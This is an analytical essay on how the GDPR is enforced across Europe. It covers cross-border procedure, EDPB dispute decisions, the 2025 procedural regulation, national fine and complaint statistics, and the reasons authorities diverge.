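The Court of Justice ruled in June 2021 (case C-645/19) that a non-lead authority may take a company to court in the authority's own country over cross-border conduct, but only where the GDPR allows that authority to act and it follows the cooperation rules. The lead authority is competent by default, and other authorities are competent only in exceptional cases. The company does not need an office in the authority's country. For conduct before 25 May 2018, the Belgian authority could continue its case under the old directive.

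The judgment confirmed that an authority can use the urgency procedure and then go to court, and that a lead authority may not ignore the others. But it gave the other authorities no general right to step in because they think the lead is slow or wrong. An authority in Brussels that wants a different result from Dublin's must still show that one of the exceptions applies.

Authorities have rarely used the urgency route. By the time of the Commission's 2024 report, authorities in Germany, Finland, Italy, Norway and Spain had adopted provisional measures, and two had asked the Board for an urgent binding decision. In 2021 Hamburg's authority barred Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, but the Board refused to make the ban final because it found too little evidence of a breach and no urgency. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, had more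 success. Its authority banned Meta in July 2023 from using behavioural advertising without consent. In October the Board told the Irish authority to impose a ban everywhere the GDPR applies, which it did on 10 November.

Norway's route took about four months, so the system can move quickly. But most of the legal argument was already settled when the Norwegian authority acted, an advantage few authorities with an urgent concern will have. The Irish authority had found in December 2022 that Meta's earlier legal basis was unlawful, and the Court of Justice had cast doubt on the basis that replaced it ten days before the Norwegian ban. The Commission also wants authorities to keep the urgency procedure for exceptional circumstances.

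### Nine disputes, then none

Most cross-border cases never involve a dispute. By 3 November 2023, authorities had registered almost 2,400 entries in their shared case system. Lead authorities had issued about 1,500 draft decisions, and 990 of these led to a final decision finding a breach. Authorities therefore made about 180 breach decisions a year on average.

In 2025, authorities registered 414 cross-border cases, started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and issued 572 final decisions. The 572 includes final decisions of any kind, while the earlier figure of 990 includes only those that found a breach, so comparing the two doesn't show that output tripled. The EDPB counts a final decision as one type of procedure, and a single case can go through several, so 572 out of 1,299 doesn't mean that authorities finished 44% of their cases. Authorities issued more final decisions than they registered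 new cases, which is a mildly encouraging sign for the backlog, but one case can produce more than one decision. The figures don't measure how long anyone waited, and they count a settled access request the same as the year's largest fine, €530 million against TikTok over transfers of European users' data to China. That inquiry ran from September 2021 to April 2025.

Objections are fairly rare. Authorities in 18 member states had reported 289 by the time of the Commission's 2024 report, 101 of them raised by German authorities. Even if each had concerned a different draft decision, four out of five drafts would have drawn none. The share of objections settled by consensus ranged from 15% for those from Germany to 100% for those from Poland.

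The Board had adopted nine binding decisions in disputes, fewer than one for every 150 drafts. Eight concerned Irish drafts about Twitter, TikTok and Meta's services, and one a French draft about the hotel group Accor. In all nine, the Board told the lead authority to amend its draft. The sample is small, and it is selective because authorities settle weak objections earlier, but it suggests that the first drafts in the biggest cases often fell short of what other authorities thought the law required.

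In 2025 the Board adopted no binding decisions. The EDPB reads this as "progress in building consensus and cooperation", and the TikTok case gives it some support, because no authority objected to the Irish draft. Other explanations fit the same number:

- **Chance.** Nine disputes in about five and a half years is 1.6 a year. If they arrived at random at that rate, about one year in five would have none.
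- **Learning.** After nine defeats, lead authorities know roughly what the others will accept and may write their drafts accordingly. The Board also adopted common guidelines on calculating fines in 2023. This is consensus of a kind, although it comes from earlier rulings more than from better dialogue.
- **Cost.** The Commission warned that each dispute takes up significant resources and delays a remedy. Some authorities may now let a draft pass although they disagree with it.
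- **Few contentious drafts.** A dispute needs a draft decision to start it. Ireland, the source of eight of the nine, issued only four fines in 2025. A case that is still under investigation can't produce a dispute.

Learning is probably the largest part of it, since the Irish authority's recent big fines have gone through without the Board having to raise them. The public figures can't settle the question, though. A yearly count of objections, including withdrawn ones, would help show whether authorities agree with the decisions or have tired of contesting them, but the EDPB's 2025 statistics on the one-stop-shop don't include that count.

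### New deadlines from April 2027

To address the delays, the Commission proposed a regulation on cross-border procedure in 2023. The European Parliament and Council adopted it as Regulation 2025/2518, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027.

Authorities can currently disagree about whether a complaint is complete enough to investigate. From 2027 the regulation will require a complainant to supply a name and contact details, information that helps identify the company, and a description of the alleged breach. An organisation that complains on someone's behalf will also have to prove its status and mandate. Authorities may not require anything else for a complaint to be admissible, although national rules on matters such as language, signatures and time limits will still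 apply. The authority that receives the complaint will have two weeks to reject it as incomplete and six weeks to send it to the presumed lead authority, which can't reconsider whether it is admissible.

Simple complaints can end early. If someone complains that a company ignored a request to see or erase their data, the authority can close the complaint once it has evidence that the company has complied. The complainant has four weeks to object. The lead authority can still pursue the company over the same conduct, for example if it keeps happening. If a case needs a decision but raises no difficult issues, the lead authority can use the regulation's simple cooperation procedure unless another authority objects within two weeks. It then has 12 months to produce a draft decision.

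In all other complaint cases, the lead authority has 15 months to produce a draft decision and can extend this once by up to 12 months in complex cases. Within the first three months, it must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues, including the planned scope. If they can't agree on the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must immediately ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Authorities that accepted the scope at this stage can't normally object to it later. This moves disputes over scope, like the one behind the T-70/23 cases, from the end of an investigation to its start, which may be the most useful change in the regulation.

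The legislators also set a deadline for the stage that took 133 days in the WhatsApp case. After receiving objections, the lead authority will have three months to revise its draft or refer the dispute. The Board then gets four weeks to check the objections before its own deadline starts, and it must hear the company on any new points. The longest permitted stages add up to about 27 months for a disputed complaint with one referral, or 39 months with the extension, compared with 32 months for the WhatsApp case. The new limits therefore cap the length of difficult cases but may not make them faster than under the old system.

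#### What happens when an authority is late?

A late draft or final decision remains valid. This protects complainants, since a company can't escape a fine because its regulator was slow, but it also means that missing a deadline has few direct consequences for the authority. The regulation relies on two other sources of pressure. If a complainant sues an authority for failing to handle a complaint, the court must take missed deadlines into account. If the lead authority overruns an extended deadline, another authority that had warned of a need to act may take provisional measures without having to prove urgency, but only in its own country.

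The deadline is also unclear for investigations that authorities open on their own initiative. The 15 months run from when the lead authority confirms that it is competent to handle a complaint, or from a Board ruling on which authority is competent. The regulation sets no starting point for an investigation without a complaint, although the chapter containing the deadline applies to such investigations too. Courts or the Board may supply one, but until they do, an inquiry like the one opened into WhatsApp in 2018 could have no clear deadline for a draft decision.

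The main establishment still determines which authority leads, and national law still governs much of the procedure. The regulation sets no time limit for appeals. The old cooperation rules will continue to apply to investigations already open on 2 April 2027 and to those into complaints lodged before then, so the new time limit for a draft decision will not cover the existing backlog.

Opinions on the regulation differ sharply. Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, expects it to improve cooperation and make procedures more efficient and predictable. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) thinks it will "fundamentally reshape" cross-border enforcement. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, acknowledged some improvements in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), published after negotiators had agreed on the text,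 but warned that the regulation could entrench old problems, create new ones and open the way to weakening the GDPR itself. During the negotiations, noyb had complained that the procedure was becoming too complicated and its deadlines too long.

The critics reasonably object that the regulation makes the procedure more complex. It adds a summary, rounds of comments, preliminary findings and a new kind of Board ruling to a procedure that authorities already found heavy, and large authorities will cope with the extra paperwork better than small ones. Still, the GDPR set no numerical limit on the stage that took three quarters of the WhatsApp case, and even a weak limit gives complainants and other authorities a rule to cite when a case runs late.

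The regulation will also produce better evidence. Each year, the Board must publish how many cross-border cases authorities open and close, how many complaints they reject and the average length of cases, but not how many objections they raise. The first 15-month deadlines will expire between July and September 2028, or up to a year later if the lead authority uses the extension.

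## How far apart are national data protection authorities under the GDPR?

The yearly statistics that the new regulation requires will cover only cross-border cases, a small part of the authorities' work. Authorities opened 414 such cases in 2025 but receive more than 100,000 complaints a year in total. They handle most complaints within one country, where no other authority can object to the result.

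Official figures cover the national authorities' work, but authorities count things differently and some don't answer every question. Countries differ by a factor of tens or hundreds on almost any measure. Part of that gap comes from the differences in counting and from where companies have their headquarters, and the rest is hard to estimate.

### Fines in 2025

In 2025 data protection authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway imposed 2,161 fines worth about €1.16 billion. Both totals are sums of the country table in the EDPB's annual report. The report's text has €1.146 billion, which is probably a mistake, since the difference is exactly what results from putting the Czech figure in Poland's row.

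| Country | Number of fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,400 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €139,500 |
| Poland | 32 | €15.3 million | €479,300 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €78,800 |
| Finland | 3 | €3.8 million | €1.3 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,300 |
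| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Lithuania | 5 | €27,000 | €5,400 |

Ireland and France accounted for 88% of the total value of fines, and 19 of the 30 countries imposed less than €1 million each. Slovakia issued a quarter of all fines, but these made up 0.04% of the total value.

Three fines make up most of the two largest totals in the EDPB's table. Ireland's total is almost entirely the €530 million fine on TikTok. In France, the data protection authority (CNIL) fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million on the same day, mainly for breaking the rules on cookies (CNIL, *Cookie regulation*, 2025). Those rules come from the e-privacy directive of 2002, which the GDPR left in place and which France applies through its own statute. The one-stop-shop does not cover them. Most of France's total therefore comes from fines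 under a directive. Without the two cookie fines, its total drops to about €11.9 million and its rank from second to sixth.

A low total in a single year can also mislead. The Dutch authority imposed €1.2 million in fines in 2025, but in August 2024 it fined the ride-hailing company Uber €290 million for sending personal data outside the EU, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection watchdogs impose €1.2bn in fines in 2024* (2025). Ireland's total fell from more than €1.5 billion in 2023 to €652 million in 2024, according to Global Relay's *Administrative fines by Irish DPC down more than 50% in 2024*.

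In 2025 Cyprus fined the Bank of Cyprus €25,000 and Finland fined S-Bank €1.8 million, 72 times as much. Both authorities found breaches of the same two provisions on data security. But the Cypriot bank had suffered a data breach, while the Finnish bank had a flaw in the service customers use to prove their identity, and the Finnish authority also found a failure to build in protection from the start. An appropriate fine also depends on a company's turnover. The difference in fines therefore doesn't prove that the two authorities would treat the same bank differently, but both cases were purely national, and nothing in the procedure would have prevented different treatment.

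### The record since 2018

By late 2023, authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, according to a longer count the European Commission published in 2024. Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion of this and Luxembourg for €746 million, nearly all of it from one fine on Amazon. All other countries together imposed about €650 million in five and a half years, including €197 million in Italy and €131 million in France. The lowest totals were in Liechtenstein (€9,600), Estonia (€201,000) and Lithuania (€435,000). Ireland's total has since reached €4.04 billion, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026).

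Ranking countries by the number of fines gives a very different order. Germany had imposed 2,106 and Spain 1,596, together more than half of all fines. Liechtenstein had imposed three, Iceland 15 and Finland 20. Population explains only some of this difference. Spain had imposed about 33 fines per million people, Germany about 25 and Finland fewer than four.

In a small country, a single fine can change even the longer record. In 2025 Estonia's authority fined Allium UPI, a wholesaler of medical goods, €3 million for exposing customer data. That was about 15 times the total fines it had imposed up to late 2023.

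#### How long complaints take

The Commission reported that national authorities' median time from receiving a complaint to closing it ranged from one to 12 months. Denmark had the shortest median (one month), followed by Spain (1.5 months) and Estonia, Greece and Ireland (three months each). Averages are higher because a few very slow cases pull them up. Average times ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania in the national replies that the EDPB (2023) compiled for the Commission's review.

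Only 20 authorities gave an average. Germany and the Netherlands, two of the five countries that receive the most complaints, did not. The times also cover only closed complaints, so a complaint that has been waiting for four years doesn't affect the median until it is closed. That is how Ireland can have a median of three months although it took about four and a half years to decide noyb's complaints about Facebook and Instagram.

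### Corrective measures per 1,000 complaints

Every authority has ten corrective powers, including fines, and the gap between authorities is also wide when all ten are counted together. In 2022 Germany adopted 3,261 decisions imposing a corrective measure, Spain 774 and Estonia 332. The Netherlands adopted 17, Iceland 10, and Czechia and Liechtenstein 8 each.

Countries with more people and companies normally have more cases, so raw counts favour them. One simple correction is to divide an authority's corrective measures by the complaints it received in the same year. In 2022, Germany received 32,300 complaints and imposed 3,261 corrective measures, or 101 per 1,000 complaints. The same calculation is possible for all eight countries for which the Commission published complaint totals.

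| Country | Complaints in 2022 | Corrective measures in 2022 | Measures per 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 271 | 89 | 328 |
| Liechtenstein | 40 | 8 | 200 |
| Germany | 32,300 | 3,261 | 101 |
| Iceland | 140 | 10 | 71 |
| Spain | 15,128 | 774 | 51 |
| France | 12,193 | 178 | 15 |
| Italy | 30,880 | 222 | 7.2 |
| Netherlands | 13,133 | 17 | 1.3 |

National authorities still differ widely after adjusting for the number of complaints they receive. Germany adopted twice as many measures per complaint as Spain and 78 times as many as the Netherlands, while Croatia adopted about 250 times as many as the Netherlands. Italy and Germany received nearly the same number of complaints, yet Germany adopted almost 15 times as many measures.

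These rates don't measure a complaint's chance of success, because they also count measures from investigations that authorities opened without a complaint. Some of the 2022 measures also ended cases that began years earlier. Complaint totals are an unreliable measure of law-breaking too. The Netherlands recorded about 750 complaints per million people in 2022 and Croatia about 70, probably because Dutch residents complain more readily or the two authorities define a complaint differently, not because Dutch companies broke the law ten times as often.

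Spain's rate of fines per complaint fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, mainly because complaints doubled. The Spanish authority imposed 378 fines in 2022, or 25 per 1,000 complaints. In 2025 it imposed 324, or about 10 per 1,000. Complaints had reached 30,931 by then, according to *Enforcement Trends in European Data Protection*, on the blog of the software vendor Captain Compliance.

### What distorts the comparison

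**Settlements.** By late 2023 authorities had closed more than 20,000 complaints through amicable settlement, most commonly in Austria, Hungary, Luxembourg and Ireland. When a company hands over the requested file and satisfies the complainant, there is usually no corrective measure, so an authority that settles many complaints looks inactive. Ireland processed 11,091 new cases in 2024. According to Mondaq's *DPC publishes annual report for 2024*, 2,673 of these went into formal complaint handling. The authority resolved the other 8,418 amicably, about 40% of the EU-wide total for the previous five and a half years. Ireland may well settle far more cases than any other country, but the two figures probably also count different things.

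Germany has a federal data protection authority and at least one in each of its 16 states, and the EDPB adds their figures together. Divided equally among 17 authorities, Germany's 3,261 measures in 2022 come to about 190 each, fewer than Estonia's single authority adopted. The total also hides any differences between states, so a country that looks strict overall could have both strict and lenient authorities. Adding the figures together distorts the normalised rate less, because the complaints are combined as well as the measures.

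Ireland leads the cases against most of the large American technology companies, and Luxembourg leads those against Amazon. Their fine totals reflect which companies are based there at least as much as how strict the authorities are. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that seven countries (Ireland, Spain, Germany, the Netherlands, France, Sweden and Luxembourg) handled 72% of the complaints that authorities refer to each other, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. Ranking Ireland first by fines is therefore misleading, but so is dividing its fines by population or complaints, because it regulates companies on behalf of people across the EU.

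The EDPB's charts of corrective measures contain no figures from Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Malta, Norway or Slovakia, so they leave out both the authority with the highest total fines and the one that imposed the most fines in 2025. Other figures are inconsistent. According to the Commission, companies challenged all 26 Romanian decisions that found a breach, yet Romania reported 134 corrective decisions for 2022 alone.

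Differences in national law also affect the counts. Slovenia told the EDPB that it could not issue GDPR fines until it passed an implementing law in 2023, and that it had used its old data protection act until then. The Czech authority cannot fine public bodies.

None of these distortions alone can plausibly explain a 78-fold difference. Even if half of the German measures were mild warnings that the Dutch authority would not have recorded, Germany's rate would still be about 39 times the Dutch one. The comparison is too crude to show that German authorities are 78 times as strict, but it is good evidence that a complaint was much more likely to coincide with formal action in Germany than in the Netherlands.

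### Independent measurements

In *Data Protection Day* (2025), the privacy group noyb used EDPB statistics to estimate how often cases end in a fine. It divided the number of fines each authority imposed between 2018 and 2023 by the total number of complaints it received and investigations it opened itself. The average was 1.3%. Slovakia had the highest share at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%, while Cyprus, Greece and Croatia were between 2.5% and 3.2%. The lowest shares were 0.03% in the Netherlands and 0.10% in France, and Poland, Finland, Sweden and Ireland were between 0.18% and 0.26%.

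The average looks right, since the Commission's 6,680 fines divided by roughly 570,000 complaints and investigations over the same period is about 1.2%. The ranking also broadly agrees with the ranking by corrective measures per 1,000 complaints, with Croatia near the top of both and the Netherlands at the bottom. But both rankings use the authorities' own complaint counts, so an error in those counts would affect both in the same way.

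It's less clear that a low share means weak enforcement. noyb, which brings cases against companies and authorities, argues that fines are what make companies comply, and it contrasts Spain's 378 fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there in 2022. But a speed camera records a breach before anyone writes a ticket, while a complaint is only an allegation. noyb's measure also gives a Slovak fine of a few hundred euros the same weight as Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023, so an authority could rank first by issuing hundreds of fines too small to affect large companies.

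#### Cross-border cases

For *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties counted only cases that affect several countries. It found 159 enforcement measures in the EDPB's register of final decisions by late 2022. Of these, 64% were reprimands, and four and a half years of cross-border enforcement had produced only 28 fines. The Council also found that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in such cases, and one decision from one other country. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says irish association* reports that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in an amicable resolution.

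The register is an imperfect source. By November 2023, about a year later, the Commission counted 990 final decisions finding a breach. Authorities can't have adopted more than 800 of those in that year alone, so either the register was incomplete or many decisions found a breach without imposing a measure. The 75% also refers to about ten decisions at most, because the Board had overruled only eight Irish drafts by November 2023. The count of reprimands is the most useful finding, because it shows that the one-stop-shop usually ends in a formal rebuke rather than a large fine.

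#### Statistical studies and a survey

In *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020), Ruohonen and Hjerppe used the text of published decisions and basic facts about them, such as the country and the articles cited, to predict the size of the fine. They expected fines to differ between countries, and studied this further in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020). *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, concluded that their work confirmed great variation between authorities. Fines in the early decisions that the review covers ranged from €90 to €50 million.

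A model like this can show that the country helps to predict the fine, but it can't easily show why, because the companies that an authority fines are not a random sample. If Ireland's fines are large because its companies are large, "Ireland" will predict a high fine even if its authority is lenient. Including turnover in the model would help to separate company size from the authority's strictness, but turnover is often hard to find because most fined companies are small and many decisions don't name them.

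A worse problem with the data is that researchers can study only the fines that authorities make public. The law firm CMS, which runs the best-known public database, says it had recorded 2,685 fines by March 2026. That is less than a third of all fines, because the official figures for 2018 to late 2023 and for 2025 add up to more than 8,800, without counting 2024. For 2025, the database had a little over 330 fines, about 15% of the 2,161 in the EDPB's table.

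The missing fines are also unevenly spread. Spain accounts for 1,048 of the database's entries, more than Italy, Romania and Poland together. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* warns that this may be because some authorities publish even fines of a few hundred euros and others don't. Surfshark's *GDPR breaches led to over €1B in fines in 2025* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Baquero and colleagues that ranked 23 authorities by how openly they disclose fines. Cyprus, Finland, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain ranked highest, and Germany, Slovakia and Austria ranked lowest. Germany and Slovakia issued 48% of all fines in 2025, so a model trained on public fines learns least about the two countries that fine most often.

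For *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, Sivan-Sevilla interviewed 16 current and former employees of data protection authorities and surveyed 18 authorities about their enforcement strategies, rather than using fines to measure strictness. The survey scored each authority on how widely it monitored companies and how coercive its sanctions were. Almost half scored medium to high on both, and the rest chose various softer or narrower approaches. Many authorities did not follow the strategy they described. Some with tough strategies did little, and some with soft ones opened many investigations and imposed many fines. The survey shows that authorities still held different ideas about enforcement after the GDPR, but their accounts of their strategies are a poor guide to what they will do.

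*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compared visits to websites whose main EU audience was in a country that had taken its first enforcement action by the end of 2018 (Austria, Germany and Hungary) with visits to other sites. Traffic declined in both groups, including before the first action in the later countries, and the effects had converged after 18 months. This suggests that early enforcement made no lasting difference to website use. It is weak evidence about compliance, since visits don't show how a site treats personal data. The date of a first action is also a weak indicator of strictness.

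### Is the gap smaller than under the directive?

Enforcement can be uniform in its text, its interpretation, its procedure and its outcomes, and the evidence is different for each.

The legal texts differ much less than they did under the directive, when Lithuania's maximum fine was €290. Lithuania's five fines in 2025 were among the smallest in the EU but averaged about €5,400, nearly 19 times the old maximum. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that Facebook's €150,000 fine in 2017 could have been between €800 million and €1.6 billion under the GDPR. Ireland later fined Meta €1.2 billion, which shows that the higher maximums have practical effects, although that fine was for a different breach. The clearest exception is Slovenia, whose national law was delayed by almost five years. That is comparable to France's delay under the directive, but it affected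 only the power to fine, and companies in Slovenia had the same duties from May 2018 as companies elsewhere.

Differences in interpretation have probably narrowed, at least where cases reach the Board or the Court of Justice. For example, a Danish district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping customers' data too long, based on ILVA's turnover alone. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether it should use the turnover of the whole corporate group. It then applied the answer and raised the fine fifteenfold to about €200,700, the level the Danish authority had originally proposed. The Court of Justice's interpretation also binds courts in every other member state.

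The Board has also gone two years without having to settle a dispute, as Mondaq reports no binding decisions in 2024 either. At the earlier rate of 1.6 disputes a year, two years without any would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so something has probably changed, whether authorities now agree more or are more reluctant to object. Purely national cases are harder to judge. The EDPB reports that companies that win in national courts mostly do so on procedural grounds or over the fine, but some won because of different interpretations of basic matters such as the right of access. Nobody counted such disagreements before 2018. The Google case of 2012 suggests that authorities often interpreted the law the same way even under the directive, so the GDPR may have had less to improve here than its legislators assumed.

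National authorities' powers have converged, but a complainant's experience still depends heavily on the country. In 2012 the Commission named seven current member states whose authorities could not impose fines. All seven have fines in the 2025 table, although courts still impose Denmark's. An earlier edition of noyb's *Data Protection Day* reported that authorities had decided only 84 of the 848 complaints the group had filed across Europe. Poland required complainants to file digitally but let them copy the case file only in Warsaw. Austria used a national clause to close many cases once the company had apparently solved the problem. Bulgaria's authority had not answered messages for years, and suing the Irish authority could cost €100,000. These criticisms come from a frequent litigant, but they are consistent with average handling times that range from two to 18 months. There are no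 comparable times from before 2018, so it's impossible to say whether the gap has widened or narrowed, though nothing suggests that it has closed.

How far outcomes differ depends on the type of case. In cross-border cases under the GDPR, the gap has narrowed almost by definition, because one lead authority now issues a single decision, whereas Google once received six. Cookie rules are an exception, because France could fine Google €325 million without any other authority's agreement, and the fine did not oblige the others to do the same.

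For the far more numerous national cases, no EU-wide record of sanctions under the directive exists, so the gap between Germany's 101 corrective measures per 1,000 complaints and the Netherlands' 1.3 could be wider or narrower than it was before the GDPR. Statistics collected under the GDPR allow a comparison of 2020 with 2022. Eight authorities reported more than 200 corrective decisions in at least one year: those of Germany, Spain, Lithuania, Estonia, Bulgaria, Italy, Slovenia and Latvia. All eight adopted more in 2022 than in 2020. Germany, the busiest, adopted 19 times as many as Italy, the least busy, in 2020 and 15 times as many in 2022. The gap among the most active authorities therefore narrowed slightly, but this comparison leaves out countries such as the Netherlands, where the gap is widest.

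Some convergence also started before the GDPR, under the old directive. Sivan-Sevilla cites a 2011 study by Bignami, which followed the authorities of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom over 30 years and found that all four had moved away from licensing and registering companies and towards inspections and fines. The GDPR's higher maximum fines surely sped this up, but some of the convergence since 2018 might have happened without a regulation.

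## Why do the differences persist under a single text?

In 2022 Germany's authorities adopted 78 times as many corrective measures per complaint as the Dutch authority did, under the same regulation, the GDPR. Lawyers, companies and campaigners variously attribute such gaps to the choices the GDPR leaves to states, disagreements about what it means, national procedure, money, and the interests of the countries where big companies settle. Some blame the way the GDPR divides work between authorities.

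These explanations can all be partly true, but each accounts for only some of the differences. For example, a country's wish to keep Meta happy can't explain how its authority treats a complaint about a local dentist, and authorities handle most complaints within a single country.

### The choices left to states

The GDPR lets member states add to or adjust some of its rules through provisions that lawyers call "opening clauses". The best known concerns the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. In their implementing laws, Sweden chose 13, Austria 14 and France 15, while Germany kept the default of 16. A 14-year-old in Salzburg could therefore agree to a game's use of her data, while one across the border in Bavaria needed a parent's consent. Companies also struggle with national rules on genetic, biometric and health data and on criminal records.

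One opening clause, Article 80(2) of the GDPR, directly affects enforcement by letting states allow non-profit groups to act against a company without a mandate from an affected person. Few states have done so, so in most of the EU a group such as noyb must first find someone whose data the company used and get their authorisation.

Opening clauses are probably the smallest cause of the differences. Most don't affect how many complaints an authority pursues or how it closes them. Many stakeholders told the European Commission for its 2024 report that fragmentation comes mainly from authorities' differing interpretations and less from these clauses. The member states defended the clauses, arguing that limited fragmentation may be acceptable and that public bodies in particular benefit from the clauses.

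### The same article, read differently

The stakeholders' clearest example was clinical trials, where authorities in three member states each took a different view of the legal basis for using patients' data.

The legal basis is the ground in Article 6 that makes a use of data lawful, and it affects patients' rights. If a trial relies on consent, a patient can withdraw it at any time, and the organisers then need another ground to keep using the data. If it relies on a task in the public interest or on the organisers' legitimate interests, the patient can only object, and the organisers can sometimes override the objection. A company that runs one trial in three countries may therefore need three information sheets and three procedures for patients who leave. The Board issued an opinion on clinical trials in January 2019, but companies were still reporting the problem five years later.

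Stakeholders also reported frequent disagreement about whether a firm is a "controller", which decides why and how to use data, or a "processor", which works on somebody else's instructions. This determines which of two companies has to respond to a complaint. They also said that some authorities either don't follow the Board's guidelines or publish national ones that conflict with them. Such conflicts can arise within a single country if it has several authorities.

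Two bodies can reconcile differing interpretations, and both are slow. The Court of Justice has recently given around 30 preliminary rulings a year on data protection, but it answers only the questions that national courts send it. The Board had adopted 35 guidelines by November 2023, which users found helpful but often too long and theoretical. The Commission asked for guidelines on scientific research in 2020 and was still waiting in July 2024.

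Companies notice differences in interpretation most, since they have to write the documents for each country. Civil society groups instead complained to the Commission about unjustified differences in how authorities handle complaints. So the ranking of interpretation as the main obstacle partly reflects who answered. But the authorities' own behaviour supports the ranking to some extent, since the legal basis is among the most frequent topics of their formal objections to each other's draft decisions, along with transparency duties and the size of fines.

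A shared interpretation is also no guarantee of a shared result, as the six national actions over Google's 2012 privacy policy showed.

### National procedure and national courts

Cross-border cases run partly on the GDPR's rules and partly on national ones, and the two don't always fit together. In *Deficient by Design?*, Gentile and Lynskey (2022) give the example of a non-profit that complains on someone else's behalf. The authority that receives the complaint and the lead authority have sometimes demanded different proof that the non-profit may do this. A complaint can therefore satisfy the first authority and fail at the second before anyone has looked at what the company did. The procedural regulation that applies from April 2027 sets common requirements for this proof.

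A single text does not change the national courts, which can undo years of enforcement work. Companies challenged 23% of the Dutch authority's decisions finding a breach. Challenges succeeded most often in Belgium, at a rate of 39%. Across the EU, companies most commonly bring challenges on procedural grounds.

The largest reversal so far came in Luxembourg. On 15 July 2021 the country's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its behavioural advertising, a record at the time. The case began with a complaint in France, and the CNPD opened its investigation in 2019, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine. Amazon appealed in October 2021. The administrative tribunal heard the case in January 2024 and upheld the decision in March 2025 (CNPD, 2025). The decision had no effect during the appeals, so Amazon did not have to pay.

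On 12 March 2026 the higher Administrative Court annulled the fine, though the CNPD (2026) stressed that the court had endorsed almost all of its reasoning. The judges agreed that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests for this advertising and that it had informed people badly. They also noted that Amazon had since complied with the CNPD's order to change its practices. But they found that the CNPD had to consider whether Amazon had been negligent, because the Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023, after the fine, that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. It did so in the Deutsche Wohnen case and a Lithuanian one.

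CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026) reports that the court also faulted the CNPD for moving to a fine almost automatically, without examining other sanctions. The court sent the whole case back to the CNPD, and Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) reported that the authority must now reassess it.

The annulment is weaker evidence of national divergence than it first appears, because the rule on negligence is an EU rule that a court in any member state would have had to apply. Luxembourg's authority was unlucky to have decided before the Court of Justice ruled. The procedure, however, was national. Luxembourg suspended the decision for more than four and a half years, and its court returned the case to the authority, whereas the Danish appeal court in the ILVA case set a new and higher fine itself.

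The reversal also changes the statistics, because the Amazon fine made up about 18% of the total value of fines that authorities had imposed by late 2023. In 2025 the CNPD issued six fines, the largest for €175,000.

Procedural rules explain delays and lost cases better than they explain how active an authority is. No such rule limited the Dutch authority to 17 corrective measures in 2022. But an authority that expects to lose in court may bring fewer cases, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

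### Staff, money and skills

Authorities blame a lack of people, money and expertise more than anything else. But their resources have grown quickly, according to the European Commission. Between 2020 and 2024, all but two authorities gained staff, and the increase exceeded 25% in 14 member states. Ireland's authority grew most, by 79%, followed by those of Estonia and Sweden (57% each) and Bulgaria (56%). Every authority's budget grew except Greece's, which fell by 15%, and Cyprus's more than doubled.

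Yet only five authorities considered their staffing adequate. Authorities report low pay, heavy workloads and, in some cases, no freedom to choose their own staff. They particularly lack people who understand new technologies, whom private companies also want to hire. Complaints add to the workload because an authority must handle every one, and a complainant can sue if it doesn't. Several authorities said that complaints they consider trivial take up time they would rather spend on their own investigations.

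The figures don't show that the fastest-growing authorities became the most active, as they should have if money were the main cause. Hungary's authority increased its staff by only 8%, but it has opened 3,332 investigations on its own initiative, more than any other except Germany's. Slovakia's authority issued the most fines in 2025, though its budget had risen by 6% in four years. Czechia fits the explanation better, since its authority lost staff and adopted just eight corrective measures in 2022.

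Growth rates are a crude test, because an authority can grow by 79% and still be small for the companies it supervises. Authorities' own answers about whether they have enough staff are no better as evidence, since a public body has good reason to say it needs more. A proper test would compare staff numbers with caseloads of similar difficulty, but authorities don't count their cases consistently enough for that.

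Resources also affect uniformity through the Board. In 2023 the German authorities devoted the equivalent of 26 full-time staff to its work, Ireland 16 and France 12. Smaller authorities say they are too small to take a full part. A few well-staffed authorities therefore largely shape the common interpretation of the GDPR, and a small authority that disagrees with a long draft decision may have nobody free to write the objection within four weeks.

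### Do host countries go easy on their companies?

A country that hosts large technology companies, as Ireland and Luxembourg do, gains jobs and tax revenue. It also funds the authority that leads cases against those companies, while most of the people whose data is at stake live elsewhere and can't vote there. Even a country that wanted to be strict would have reason to spend too little, because its taxpayers bear the cost of protecting users across the EU. A company from outside the EU can choose where to put its European headquarters, and so largely which authority supervises it. heise online's *GDPR*, a German report on the new procedural regulation, calls the regulation's main subject the "Ireland problem".

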